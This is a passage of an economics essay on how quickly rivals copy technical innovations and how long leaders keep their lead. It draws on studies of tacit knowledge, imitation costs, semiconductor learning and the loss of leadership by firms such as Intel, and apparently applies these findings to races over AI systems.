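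In 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. They got a good measurement only in June 1999, after another week of work together in Glasgow. The Glasgow group said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a figure when several runs agreed, whereas their visitor would go on making tiny changes to the apparatus for days. The visitor also halved the two and a half hours they spent pumping out air before each run, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for exploring. Hanging the crystal from a much shorter thread, as the visitor did, wasted fewer set-ups. In the model's terms, the visits raised q and reduced t.

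The Russians may not have hidden any of this. Collins distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge, and deliberate concealment accounts for only part of one of them. Experts may not realise that a visitor needs to be told a detail, or may not know themselves that it matters. Other things are easy to point to but hard to describe, and people can do some things, such as speak grammatically, without knowing how they do them. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the 20-year delay. But Western scientists also had trouble deciding whether to trust the result, and could not rule out that the Russians had better crystals.

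Collins had earlier traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968 and announced in 1970. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from others through visits, phone calls or new staff.

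Collins explained one cause of failure in an interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

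Yet someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to lengthen the leak delay more than it raises the cost of copying. It offers much less protection once a rival has hired someone who has it, or hosted them for long enough.

### Why copiers need research of their own

Hearing how something works is not much use to people who can't understand it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) is named for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. It argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one study it cites, students who had learned the programming language Pascal were much better at learning another, LISP, than students who had never programmed. Similarly, firms that do their own research make better use of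 other people's.

A follower therefore can't save the whole cost of research by waiting for the leader's results. It has to keep a research group going, partly to understand them. Cohen and Levinthal also warn that a firm that fails to invest early in a field may be unable to build a capability there later, because it knows too little to learn from others.

This gives some support to Bostrom's idea that a follower can drop too far back to benefit from the leader's discoveries. In the model, q would fall as the gap grew. If it fell from 0.25 to 0.05, copying an advance would take as many tests as discovering it. Below that, the leader would produce advances faster than the follower could copy them, and the gap would keep widening. But this describes a follower that has neglected its own research. A developer that works on the same problems and is only slightly less successful already has most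 of the knowledge it needs, so its q would probably stay high.

### Experience and equipment

In manufacturing, much of the knowledge comes from production itself. When a factory starts making a new memory chip, as many as 90% of the chips may be faulty. Engineers can eventually get the share of faulty chips below 10% by studying run after run. A rival with the same design still has to work through many of the same faults in its own factory.

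Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much firms learn from each other's production experience. They used quarterly data on 32 firms and seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Each time a firm's accumulated experience doubled, its costs fell by about 20%. A firm learned more than three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one, and whether the other firm was in the same country mattered little.

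Suppose an industry has only two producers, and the leader has made ten million chips and the follower one million. If each learned only from its own production, the follower's costs would be about 2.1 times the leader's. If a chip made by the other firm counts for 0.3 of a chip of one's own, roughly what Irwin and Klenow found, the follower has the experience of making 4 million chips and the leader 10.3 million, so the follower's costs are only about 36% higher. A firm learns less from a rival's chip than from one of its own, but in the real industry rivals made so many chips that firms typically gained more experience from everyone else's production than from their own.

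Irwin and Klenow had no direct data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares by making assumptions about how the firms competed. They also could not tell how the knowledge travelled. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) gives similar estimates, with costs falling by about 22% for each doubling and a lot of learning across borders. But Goldberg and colleagues think much of this learning depends on companies choosing to share what they know, through licences, joint research and foreign investment. They found no country outside the United States whose chip industry had developed without substantial foreign technology. They think China has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had less access to that technology than American allies did. Leaders who control access to their technology can evidently make copying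 slower and more expensive.

A lead based on experience also lasts only as long as the experience is useful. Irwin and Klenow found that learning from one generation of memory chips helped little with the next, so each new generation gave rivals nearly a fresh start. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) studied another type of memory chip and found that learning did carry over between generations and seemed to give firms a competitive advantage. How long such a lead lasts may therefore vary even between closely related products.

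Finally, a follower may know what to do but lack the facilities to do it. A new chip factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024), and knowing the leader's results doesn't make it much cheaper to build. Suppose the leader spends $20 billion on a factory and $5 billion on experiments. The follower saves four-fifths of the cost of the experiments but none of the cost of the factory, so it spends $21 billion, or 84% of what the leader spent.

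Building test facilities takes time too. If the follower in the model had to spend three years building one after the leak, its lag with one-month tests would rise from 16 months to 52, and the lead would grow from 0.8 advances to 2.6. A follower that expected to need the facility could avoid most of the extra delay, though not the expense, by starting to build before it knew what the leader had found.

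### Knowing that it can be done

Knowing that the leader has succeeded helps a rival even if the rival learns nothing about the method. When researchers try something new and fail, they can't tell whether they haven't yet found the right approach or there isn't one. Suppose a team starts out thinking there is an even chance that a result is possible, and that if it is, each test has a 5% chance of achieving it. After 20 failures the team should put the chance that the result is possible at about one in four, and its funders may well prefer another project. A team that knows someone else has achieved the result doesn't have this reason to stop, because it knows the result is possible.

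Collins quotes a physicist whose laboratory regularly built helium-neon lasers as staff projects. Lining them up took so much patience that nobody would have believed in them without knowing that they worked, but the physicist said that "once you know it will go you can do it". The Glasgow group showed similar persistence. After the first visits, its members spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging a piece of sapphire that the Russians had left them, without success. The visitor then admitted that the piece was not as good as he had said. They carried on because they had watched him work and believed the Russian results.

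News of a success also tends to travel faster than the method. Most British laser scientists learned about the TEA laser from a short item in *New Scientist*, months before the first technical article and long before they could have built one from published information. The Canadian laboratory could hide its success only by keeping the whole device secret, which it did for two years. A company could do the same with a new AI system, but it couldn't sell the system during that time.

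## What has copying cost, and how long has it taken?

Most of what economists know about the cost of copying comes from asking companies, which typically put it at 40% to 80% of what the innovator spent. Almost all the answers come from manufacturers, and most are more than thirty years old.

### Forty-eight new products

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first attempt to measure imitation costs, in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). They collected figures on 48 new chemical, drug, electronics and machinery products from major firms in the north-eastern United States, chosen more or less at random. On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

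That is a much smaller saving than in the earlier invented example, where copying cost a fifth as much as discovery. The example counted only tests, whereas Mansfield's team counted everything a copier spent to get its version on sale, including the factory, the production start-up and the marketing. Suppose those three items made up 60% of the innovator's spending and, like the chip factory, cost the copier just as much. If the copier's total was 65% of the innovator's, it would have spent only an eighth as much on the remaining work. Findings can therefore be very cheap to copy even when the average ratio is 65%.

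The averages also describe few of the products well. For about half of them, the copier's cost was below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. Times varied even more. For about half the products, the copier took less than 40% or more than 100% of the innovator's time. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to develop, often because rivals lacked the know-how the innovator had gained from making related products. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, attributes much of the variation in cost to three things: the share of the original cost that went to research, whether the product was a drug under federal regulation, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented.

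Nobody had yet copied 14 of the 48 products, so for those the team used detailed estimates from the innovating firms. The team considered these estimates reliable, but a firm may well overestimate how hard its own product is to copy. Leaving out the 14 would have biased the results the other way, because they probably included some of the hardest products to copy. The study also covered only legal imitation, and someone who stole the blueprints could presumably have copied a product faster or at lower cost.

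Patents often failed to delay copying for long. Rivals imitated 60% of the patented successes within four years of launch. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of copying their patented products by a median of 11%. The estimated increase was at least 100% in six of 33 cases, a set that included some unpatented products. For two unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker by disclosing information they had kept secret.

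### When the copier starts

Mansfield's team measured copying time from the day the copier began its own research. The copier's total lag therefore also depends on when it begins, which depends on when it hears about the innovation.

The best-known evidence on this is another study by Mansfield, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), which covered 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. According to *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006), its main result was that competitors learned of a company's development efforts within 12 to 18 months, and learned how the finished product worked about a year after its development.

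Suppose the original took five years to develop, so that a copy takes 3.5 years. A rival that hears of the project after 18 months and starts at once will finish on the day of the launch. A rival that starts a year after the launch, when it knows how the product works, will finish 4.5 years behind. Both rivals work equally fast, and the whole difference comes from their starting dates. In general, a rival that starts s years after the leader finishes

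s + 0.7D − D = s − 0.3D

years behind, where D is the leader's development time.

The early rival's result is probably too optimistic. The 70% figure comes mostly from products that already existed and that rivals succeeded in copying. Eighteen months into a five-year project, the leader doesn't yet know what will work, so a rival that has heard only of the decision has little to copy. By the same formula, a rival that heard of a ten-year project after 18 months would finish 18 months before the leader, which it couldn't do by copying. If early news saves no work, the early rival needs the full five years and finishes 18 months behind. The actual result is presumably somewhere between that and a tie.

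The late rival's lag of 4.5 years is a more realistic estimate, but it is uncertain because relative copying times varied widely in Mansfield's data. If the copy took 40% as long as the original, the rival would be three years behind, and if it took just as long, six years. About half of the products fell outside even that 40% to 100% range.

A lag of 4.5 years is 90% of the leader's five-year discovery interval. If the leader began another five-year project on launch day, it would have six months left when the copy went on sale. A late copier in these industries would therefore be about one product behind.

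The leak times may be less reliable than they look. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) uses a 2014 survey of firms in Flanders, with questions modelled on Mansfield's. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether a research decision had leaked or a rival had copied a product, but they found it difficult to say even roughly how long the leak had taken. The analysis mainly uses the yes-or-no answers, which support the claim that leaks made imitation more likely. Firms with more patents faced less imitation, but their patents had no significant effect on leaks.

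### What research managers reported

Larger surveys asked managers about their industry as a whole. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) received replies from 650 American research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers said that major innovations took longer and cost more to duplicate than typical ones, and that products were usually slightly easier to duplicate than manufacturing processes. On average, they rated doing their own research highest as a way to learn about a rival's technology, which fits the argument that a copier needs its own research group.

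Harabi (1991), in *Innovation versus Imitation*, put similar questions to 358 Swiss firms in 1988. The median answers were:

| Innovation | Cost of copying, as a share of the original cost | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 80% | about 24 months |
| Major, unpatented | 50% | about 16 months |
| Typical, patented | 70% | about 18 months |
| Typical, unpatented | 40% | about 10 months |

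If a Swiss copier also waited a year to learn how the product worked, as Mansfield's American firms did, it would finish between 22 months and three years after the innovator. That is shorter than the 4.5 years in the example, mainly because few of these innovations can have taken five years to develop. The gap between patented and unpatented innovations may overstate the effect of patents, since firms have more reason to patent innovations that a patent would protect well.

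Few firms could copy an innovation. The typical American respondent thought that three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, and the median Swiss answer was three. For typical innovations, the American answer was six to ten and the Swiss answer was five or six. Most firms in an industry therefore don't threaten the leader's advantage in a major innovation, but one capable rival is enough to end it.

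The estimates from both countries are managers' opinions. Levin and colleagues asked about typical experience in each industry, and managers in the same industry disagreed so much about the cost of duplication that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the strict level the researchers used. Managers agreed more about how long duplication took.

The American managers generally rated lead time, and the experience a firm gains by producing first, as better protection than patents. But their ratings of lead time had almost no relation to how long duplication took. Levin and colleagues find this reasonable, because a firm can sign up customers and lower its production costs while it is alone in the market, and so profit from being first even if rivals copy it quickly and cheaply. Executives who call lead time their best protection may therefore have only a few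 months in mind. A lead that short can make a company a lot of money and still be far too brief for anything irreversible.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, repeated the exercise with a better questionnaire, which 1,478 American research laboratories answered in 1994. Each laboratory reported the percentage of its recent innovations for which each form of protection had been effective. For new products, the averages were 53% for lead time, 51% for secrecy and 35% for patents. For new processes, which outsiders seldom see, secrecy came first at 51%, followed by lead time at 38% and patents at 23%.

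Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that appeared in both a 1983 survey and their own 1994 survey, using only the large firms from the later one. In 1983, secrecy was not among the top two ways of protecting new products in any of these industries. By 1994, it was among the top two in 24. The two surveys used different scales, but secrecy also ranked just behind lead time in a 1995 pilot survey with a scale much like the 1983 one. Cohen and colleagues do not know why secrecy became so much more important. If firms also got better at keeping secrets, Mansfield's leak times from the 1980s would be too short for the 1990s. But the firms surveyed did not say how long their secrets lasted, and a secret can be effective if it lasts just long enough for the firm to launch first.

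### How soon competitors arrived

Historical records don't depend on managers' memories. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, dated the arrival of competitors for 46 major new products in the United States. At the start of the twentieth century, competitors began to enter an average of almost 33 years after a product's first sale. For products launched between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years.

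Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall largely to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and also to growing markets. A competitor may have stayed out of a small market that it could easily have entered, so the 33-year figure probably overstates how long the pioneers of 1900 were technically ahead. The data also cover only 46 products over a century, so the average for any one period depends on a modest number of cases.

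The modern figure agrees well with Mansfield's finding that rivals copied most patented successes within four years. If a copy took 3.5 years, as in the example, a competitor that entered 3.4 years after the launch must have begun work at about the time of the launch. Some rivals evidently start work on their own version before they fully understand the original product.

Citations can show how quickly ideas spread between firms. Adams and colleagues studied the 200 American firms that did the most research and development, using about 230,000 of their scientific papers from 1981 to 1999 and 356,000 of their patents. They estimated that other firms were most likely to cite a paper 3.3 years after it was published and a patent after 4.8 years, so science spread about 50% faster than patented technology.

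Adams and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. Scientists get credit for publishing first, so they have a reason to share results quickly. Patent offices may take longer than journals, and inventors may rely on older knowledge than scientists do. Firms cited university papers only slightly sooner (after 3.0 years) than they cited each other's, which suggests that firms didn't long delay the results they published, though the data don't cover results they never published.

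These lags include the time that everyone, even the firm that made the discovery, takes to do and publish the next piece of work, so they don't measure how long a rival needs to catch up. A fairer measure of the outsiders' disadvantage is how much later they cite a finding than the firm's own staff do. Firms' citations to their own papers peaked after 1.7 years and to their own patents after 3.0 years, so outsiders were about 1.6 years behind on papers and 1.8 years behind on patents. Those figures are close to Mansfield's leak times, though they measure different things. Citation lags start when the paper or patent appears, so any earlier period of secrecy would add to the outsiders' delay.

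### Drugs and chemicals

Among the industries in these studies, drug and chemical research comes closest to a slow physical search. Researchers must make and test many substances, and a drug needs years of trials. If slow search were enough to protect a leader, new drugs should be among the hardest products to copy.

Without patents, new drugs would be among the easier inventions to copy. Mansfield notes that rivals could often have worked out a new drug's composition and begun producing it quickly and cheaply. Finding the molecule takes years, but a competent chemist can identify it from the product. Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles and several types of industrial machinery were very costly to duplicate even though patents did little to protect them, presumably because such complex products are hard to take apart and understand. The cost of copying thus depends less on how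 long the original search took than on how much a rival can learn from the finished product.

Drug companies get much of their protection from the law instead. The firms in Mansfield's sample estimated that patents raised the cost of copying a drug by about 30%, compared with 10% in chemicals and 7% in electronics and machinery. The managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues also reported the largest effect in drugs. Patents work well for drugs because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are the same, but may struggle to decide whether two machines do the same job in the same way. Mansfield's firms said they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection, and most of those were drugs.

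This protection depends on courts enforcing it. Levin and colleagues remark that foreign governments often limited, openly or tacitly, what American firms could do with their drug patents. A government racing another for a decisive advantage is very unlikely to respect its rival's patents, so the drug industry's long commercial leads are a poor guide to that kind of race. Safety rules may also delay a copier in peacetime if it has to repeat some of the tests, but a government in a hurry could waive those rules.

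Where a product gives itself away, a firm can still hide how it makes the product. The survey by Cohen and colleagues shows how heavily drug and chemical firms depend on this. The table gives the average percentage of innovations for which each form of protection was effective:

| Industry | Secrecy, products | Lead time, products | Patents, products | Secrecy, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 54 | 50 | 50 | 68 |
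| Basic chemicals | 48 | 38 | 39 | 58 |
| Miscellaneous chemicals | 71 | 56 | 40 | 76 |
| Semiconductors | 60 | 53 | 27 | 58 |
| Computers | 44 | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| All industries | 51 | 53 | 35 | 51 |

Chemical firms sometimes patent some elements of an innovation and keep others secret. One chemical executive explained the worry about patents by asking Cohen and colleagues, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" Computer makers, whose products changed quickly, relied more on being first to market.

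The citation data show a sharper contrast between the fields. Firms built on their own patents at a similar pace in all three, with citations peaking after 3.05 years in chemicals and drugs and 2.96 years in computers and communications. Citations by other firms peaked after 5.8 years in chemicals and 5.4 in drugs, but only 3.8 in computers and communications. Other firms were therefore 2.8 years behind the originator in chemicals, 2.4 in drugs and 0.8 in computers and communications.

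Chemical and drug firms thus seem to have had longer leads, as one would expect where tests are slow. But patent law would explain those leads equally well, since a rival that can't legally sell anything close to a patented molecule has less reason to build on it and may wait. Ignorance of rivals' work seems unlikely to be the cause, at least in drugs, because drug and biotechnology firms cited other firms' science faster than firms in any other industry, at 2.4 years. They apparently kept up with each other's science but were slower to build on each other's inventions.

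### Making a thing and using it widely

All these figures measure the time until a rival can make something, or at least builds on it. Adoption, the spread of a technology among its potential users, usually takes much longer. Mansfield studied important new techniques, such as the continuous mining machine, in the American coal, steel, railway and brewing industries. After a technique's first commercial use, it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to begin using it. A firm that had begun might still use the old method for most of its output.

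Delays between countries have been even longer. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster.

Many of the late adopters were not trying to catch up, so their delay does not show that a leader can expect to stay ahead for 45 years. They may have been too poor to buy the technology, or had little use for it. Mansfield found that adoption was faster when the innovation was more profitable and slower when it needed a large investment. Users can also resist a technology, as when some branches of the American painters' union refused to use the spray gun, though their members could have learned to operate it. A rival government that believes its survival is at stake would behave more like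 a competitor copying a product than a railway deciding whether to replace its locomotives.

Mansfield also reports that firms that were slow to adopt a technique then replaced their old methods faster than the early users had, and that the same was true of countries. Firms and countries that spent more on research in the relevant industry were also relatively quick to adopt others' inventions. The countries that raise the average delay are therefore mostly not the ones a leader would worry about.

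Multinational companies shorten the delay by transferring technology abroad themselves. In the 1960s, about 27% of the technologies that American firms sent to their subsidiaries in developed countries were less than five years old, compared with about 75% between 1969 and 1978. The firms were more reluctant to send processes abroad than products, because they thought it was harder to tell whether a foreign firm was copying a process.

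The delay that matters depends on what the lead is for. A rival that wants to deter an attack may need only a few working weapons, so the relevant delay is the time it takes to copy them. To match living standards or industrial output, a rival must also get the technology into thousands of workplaces. According to Adams and colleagues, the economist Joseph Berliner argued in 1976 that a poor bonus system had undermined the Soviet economy's productive efficiency. A country with good laboratories can still lag badly if its managers gain little from using what the laboratories produce.

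The leader faces the same delay at home. Suppose it takes ten years to spread an invention through its own industry, and a rival starts copying the invention a year after launch and finishes 3.5 years later. The rival will then have its own version 4.5 years after launch, before the leader is halfway through putting the original to use.

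## How often have technical leaders been overtaken?

A rival that copies an innovation may later overtake the innovator. Most firms that were first to sell a new kind of product have lost the lead. Firms that already dominate an established market have kept their lead longer, often for decades. Most of the evidence is about sales, though, and a company can lead in sales without having the best technology.

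### What became of the pioneers

Until the early 1990s, most research suggested that being first brought a lasting advantage. Much of it used PIMS, a business database in which pioneers had an average market share of 29% and almost half led their markets. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) suspected that these figures overstated the pioneers' success. The database covered only surviving businesses, and a single person at each one reported whether it had been a pioneer. More than half of the businesses claimed to have been pioneers, including several competitors in the same market.

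Golder and Tellis relied instead on accounts written while each market was developing. They used 450 articles and 125 books to identify the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories, from cameras to personal computers. They found that 47% of these pioneers had failed, meaning that their original brand was no longer sold in that category. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failures as zero, and only four of the 36 still led their markets.

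Leaving out the failures would raise the average share to 19%, which accounts for about half of the difference from the older figure. Golder and Tellis think the rest is probably due to followers whom people remember as pioneers. MITS, for example, was selling a personal computer before Apple, which many people credit with the first one. The firms that led each market when it first grew quickly had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. They had a 28% market share and a failure rate of 8%, much like the "pioneers" in the older surveys.

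Pioneers did worst where technology changed most. They failed in 67% of the categories of durable goods, such as video recorders, but in 28% of the others. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer's lead lasted a median of five years. Later in that period, competitors typically arrived three or four years after the pioneer, so many pioneers probably lost first place soon after their first competitor appeared.

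These results depend partly on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to office copying because 3M and others sold copiers first. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they consider a separate market. Reclassifying Xerox would raise the number of pioneers still in the lead only from four to five, but other markets might be open to the same objection. However, if every subcategory counts as a market, almost any leader could be called a pioneer. The choice of categories also favoured pioneers, since 12 came from a list known for its long-lasting leaders and seven had famous pioneers.

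### How long an advantage lasts

Lieberman and Montgomery's review finds that pioneers fairly often have a larger market share than later entrants, but that the evidence on profit and survival is mixed. It also finds that pioneers' advantages tend to fade.

*Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) estimates that pioneers are more profitable than followers for about 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Customers continued to favour the pioneers, but the pioneers' higher costs outweighed this benefit. A pioneer could stay more profitable if it had patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about the alternatives. A pioneer can have any of these after losing its technical lead.

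Market share can take even longer to erode. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, studied 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods. The longer a pioneer had been alone in the market, the larger its advantage in market share. Second entrants took more than two decades to eliminate that advantage, and later entrants were still behind. But the study covered only surviving brands and so left out pioneers that collapsed early, which is one reason its finding of two decades is compatible with Golder and Tellis's median of five years.

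Established leaders are a better comparison for a developer that is already on top. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Key Elements of Long-Term Market Leadership* summarises a study by Golder, Irwin and Mitra, who recorded the leading brands in 125 categories in seven years between 1921 and 2010. The time it took for half of the leaders to lose first place ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. If the risk were the same every year, a leader's chance of losing first place would be between 1.3% and 5.6% a year. Brands that lost the lead almost never regained it.

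A company can also renew its lead, as Samsung did in memory chips. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, it entered each new generation before its rivals, earned high profits while it had little competition, and reinvested them in the next generation. Experience with one generation of these chips may help only a little with the next, so Samsung's ability to pay for another early start was probably a large part of its advantage. But in Europe, the pioneers of second-generation mobile phone networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived, according to a 2016 study described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*.

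### Why sales are a poor measure of capability

Many studies use market share because it is easy to measure. VanderWerf and Mahon found in 1997 that this choice made researchers far more likely to conclude that pioneers had an advantage. When they excluded market share and avoided several other questionable methods, the advantage disappeared, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

Customers may stay with a pioneer out of habit, or because switching is expensive. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of discount grocers in Trondheim, Norway, where the first chains kept an advantage even though their rivals' shops were essentially similar. Coca-Cola is one of the four pioneers that Golder and Tellis found still leading, but they suspect that the cocaine and caffeine in its original recipe contributed as much to repeat purchases as being first did.

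Loyal customers therefore make technical leads look longer than they are. But companies also lose first place for reasons that would not apply in a race between governments. A company may decide that staying ahead isn't worth the cost, and live off its existing products or sell itself to a larger firm. A government that believed its survival depended on its lead would keep spending. If we judge by commercial history, we could overestimate or underestimate how long a government's lead would last, and it is hard to tell which.

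### Why leaders stay with the old method

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, explain how a country can lose its lead even though each of its firms makes sensible decisions. In their model, technology usually improves gradually through practice, which widens the leader's advantage. Occasionally a new method appears that will eventually be better than the old one, but at first works less well than the old one does for experienced users.

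Suppose workers in the leading country make 100 units a day with the old method and earn $150, so each unit costs $1.50 in wages. With the new method they would make only 80 units a day at first, at a cost of $1.88 each, so no firm there wants to switch. Workers in the other country earn $100. The new method costs $1.25 a unit there, which is cheap enough to compete with the leader. The follower adopts it, improves with practice and eventually overtakes. In general, the follower can profitably start using the new method when

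A(new) / A(old) > w(follower) / w(leader)

where A(new) is a beginner's output per worker with the new method, A(old) is the leader's output per worker with the old one, and w is the wage in each country. In the example, 0.8 is greater than 0.67.

In the model, the leader is overtaken only if the difference in wages is large, the new method looks unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old method doesn't help much with the new one, and the new method eventually becomes much better. Brezis and colleagues think something like this happened to the Dutch in the eighteenth century. The Dutch led in shipping, banking and trade and had little interest in cotton spinning, which the somewhat poorer English took up. Dutch income per head was about 50% higher than Britain's in 1700 but about 12% lower by 1820.

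A government could avoid this trap by paying firms to adopt the new method early, if it could tell which new method would win. That is difficult if the only way to find out is to try each one.

Dominant companies have a similar problem, because a new product partly replaces one that they already profit from. According to earlier theory summarised by Brezis and colleagues, a monopolist that could be certain of its research results would still innovate before its rivals, but under uncertainty it may make less effort than they do. Leaders may therefore be easier to overtake in fields that depend on experiment, where research results are hard to predict.

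### Why leaders misread a new design

Some leaders invest heavily in the next technology and still lose their lead. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. The basic components hardly changed between the 1960s and the 1980s, but the way they worked together changed four times, and each time a new entrant took the lead.

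| Type of aligner | Leading firms' share of sales | Earlier leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt 44%, Kasper 17% | |
| Proximity | Canon 67% | Kasper 8% |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer 78% | Canon 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA 55% | Perkin-Elmer 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon 70% | GCA 12% |

Kasper had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask. A proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them and works well only if the gap is exactly the right width everywhere. Kasper brought out a proximity aligner that same year, before Canon did, but it had only slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap. When customers complained of inaccuracy, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' processing, which had been the usual cause of trouble with its older machines. Its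 engineers then examined Canon's much better aligner and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

Henderson and Clark's explanation is that an established firm organises its teams and habits around the design it knows, while a newcomer has no such habits to unlearn. GCA had a separate group of engineers for each component, so few people were responsible for understanding the interactions between components that Nikon had changed. GCA also called Nikon's machine a copy at first.

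Kasper had other problems, including several changes of top management. Henderson and Clark also chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to study, so leaders probably fall less often elsewhere. And a leader can survive a serious mistake of this kind. Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive small copier and lost half its market share in that time, but Golder and Tellis still list it as the market leader in copiers.

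### How Intel lost its manufacturing lead

Individual cases can show how leaders fall, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because people tend to remember the dramatic ones. It is also hard to tell at the time which leads will last. In 1967 the magazine *Financial World* praised the restaurant chain Howard Johnson's as strongly entrenched. In 1993 Brezis and colleagues thought they might be watching Japan overtake the United States, but it did not.

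Intel's position looked secure too. Shortly before Brian Krzanich became its chief executive in 2013, the analyst who writes Stratechery called Intel the best microprocessor manufacturer in the world. Five years later, Stratechery's *Intel and the Danger of Integration* conceded that this was out of date. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, was already producing samples with its 7-nanometre process, and Intel's competitor AMD was going to sell processors made with it before Intel had an equivalent. TechPowerUp's *Analyst Firm Susquehanna* (2018) reports that by September 2018 an analyst at the investment firm Susquehanna thought TSMC was winning most orders for the most advanced designs.

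In July 2020 Intel announced that its 7-nanometre process was 12 months behind schedule and that it might use a competitor's factories (Pressman, 2020, *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement*). According to a more precise account quoted by SemiWiki, the share of working chips was 12 months behind target, but the products would be only six months late. The process names exaggerate the gap between Intel and TSMC, because Intel's earlier 10-nanometre process packed in transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometre one. Still, Intel had fallen behind within about five years, after leading for decades. Its market share gave little sign of this, because it still sold most of the world's processors for personal computers.

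South China Morning Post's *How a decision 15 years ago contributed to Intel’s fall from grace* attributes Intel's decline to its practice of both designing and making its chips, which had been an advantage for decades. Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and other companies without factories sent their designs to TSMC, and TSMC's lead grew as those companies succeeded in mobile phones. TSMC could therefore learn from making many companies' chips, while Intel learned mostly from making its own.

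Neither of the theories above fits this case especially well. Intel did not reject the next generation of technology, and it is hard to tell from outside whether its engineers misunderstood that technology. TSMC did not overtake Intel with radically new equipment, either. TSMC planned two versions of its 7-nanometre process, and only the second used extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. TSMC and Samsung planned to start using EUV by 2019, and Intel in 2021.

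### Why nobody has copied ASML's machines

All three companies had to buy their EUV machines from ASML, a Dutch firm founded in 1984. In the early 2000s, ASML had overtaken Nikon, the last leader in Henderson and Clark's study. ASML delivered its first pre-production EUV machines in 2010, and chipmakers began using EUV in volume around 2019. Through 2025, no other company had sold a production EUV machine.

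EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in the previous generation of machines, so it can print much finer patterns. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Engineers needed decades of experiments to make all this work together reliably, and a rival could not learn how to polish the mirrors by taking a finished machine apart.

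A rival would also need suppliers. ASML bought Cymer, which makes the light sources, in 2013, and in 2016 it bought a stake in the chip-equipment business of Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors. Lieberman and Montgomery list four things that can protect a pioneer: technology it can keep to itself, scarce resources it can secure first, customers who would find it hard to switch, and products that become more valuable as more people use them. ASML has at least the first three.

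ASML's customers helped it stay ahead. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all bought shares in the company in 2012 and contributed to its research. ASML also had income from its older machines while EUV was unfinished. This income mattered because early entrants in lithography have failed when other suppliers' masks and light-sensitive chemicals were not ready, according to a study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite.

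Fifteen years as the only supplier is a long time in an industry where at least five firms held the lead between 1965 and 1986. A lead that long would be less remarkable for a consumer brand. At the rates implied by Golder, Irwin and Mitra's study, between 42% and 82% of leading brands would keep first place for 15 years.

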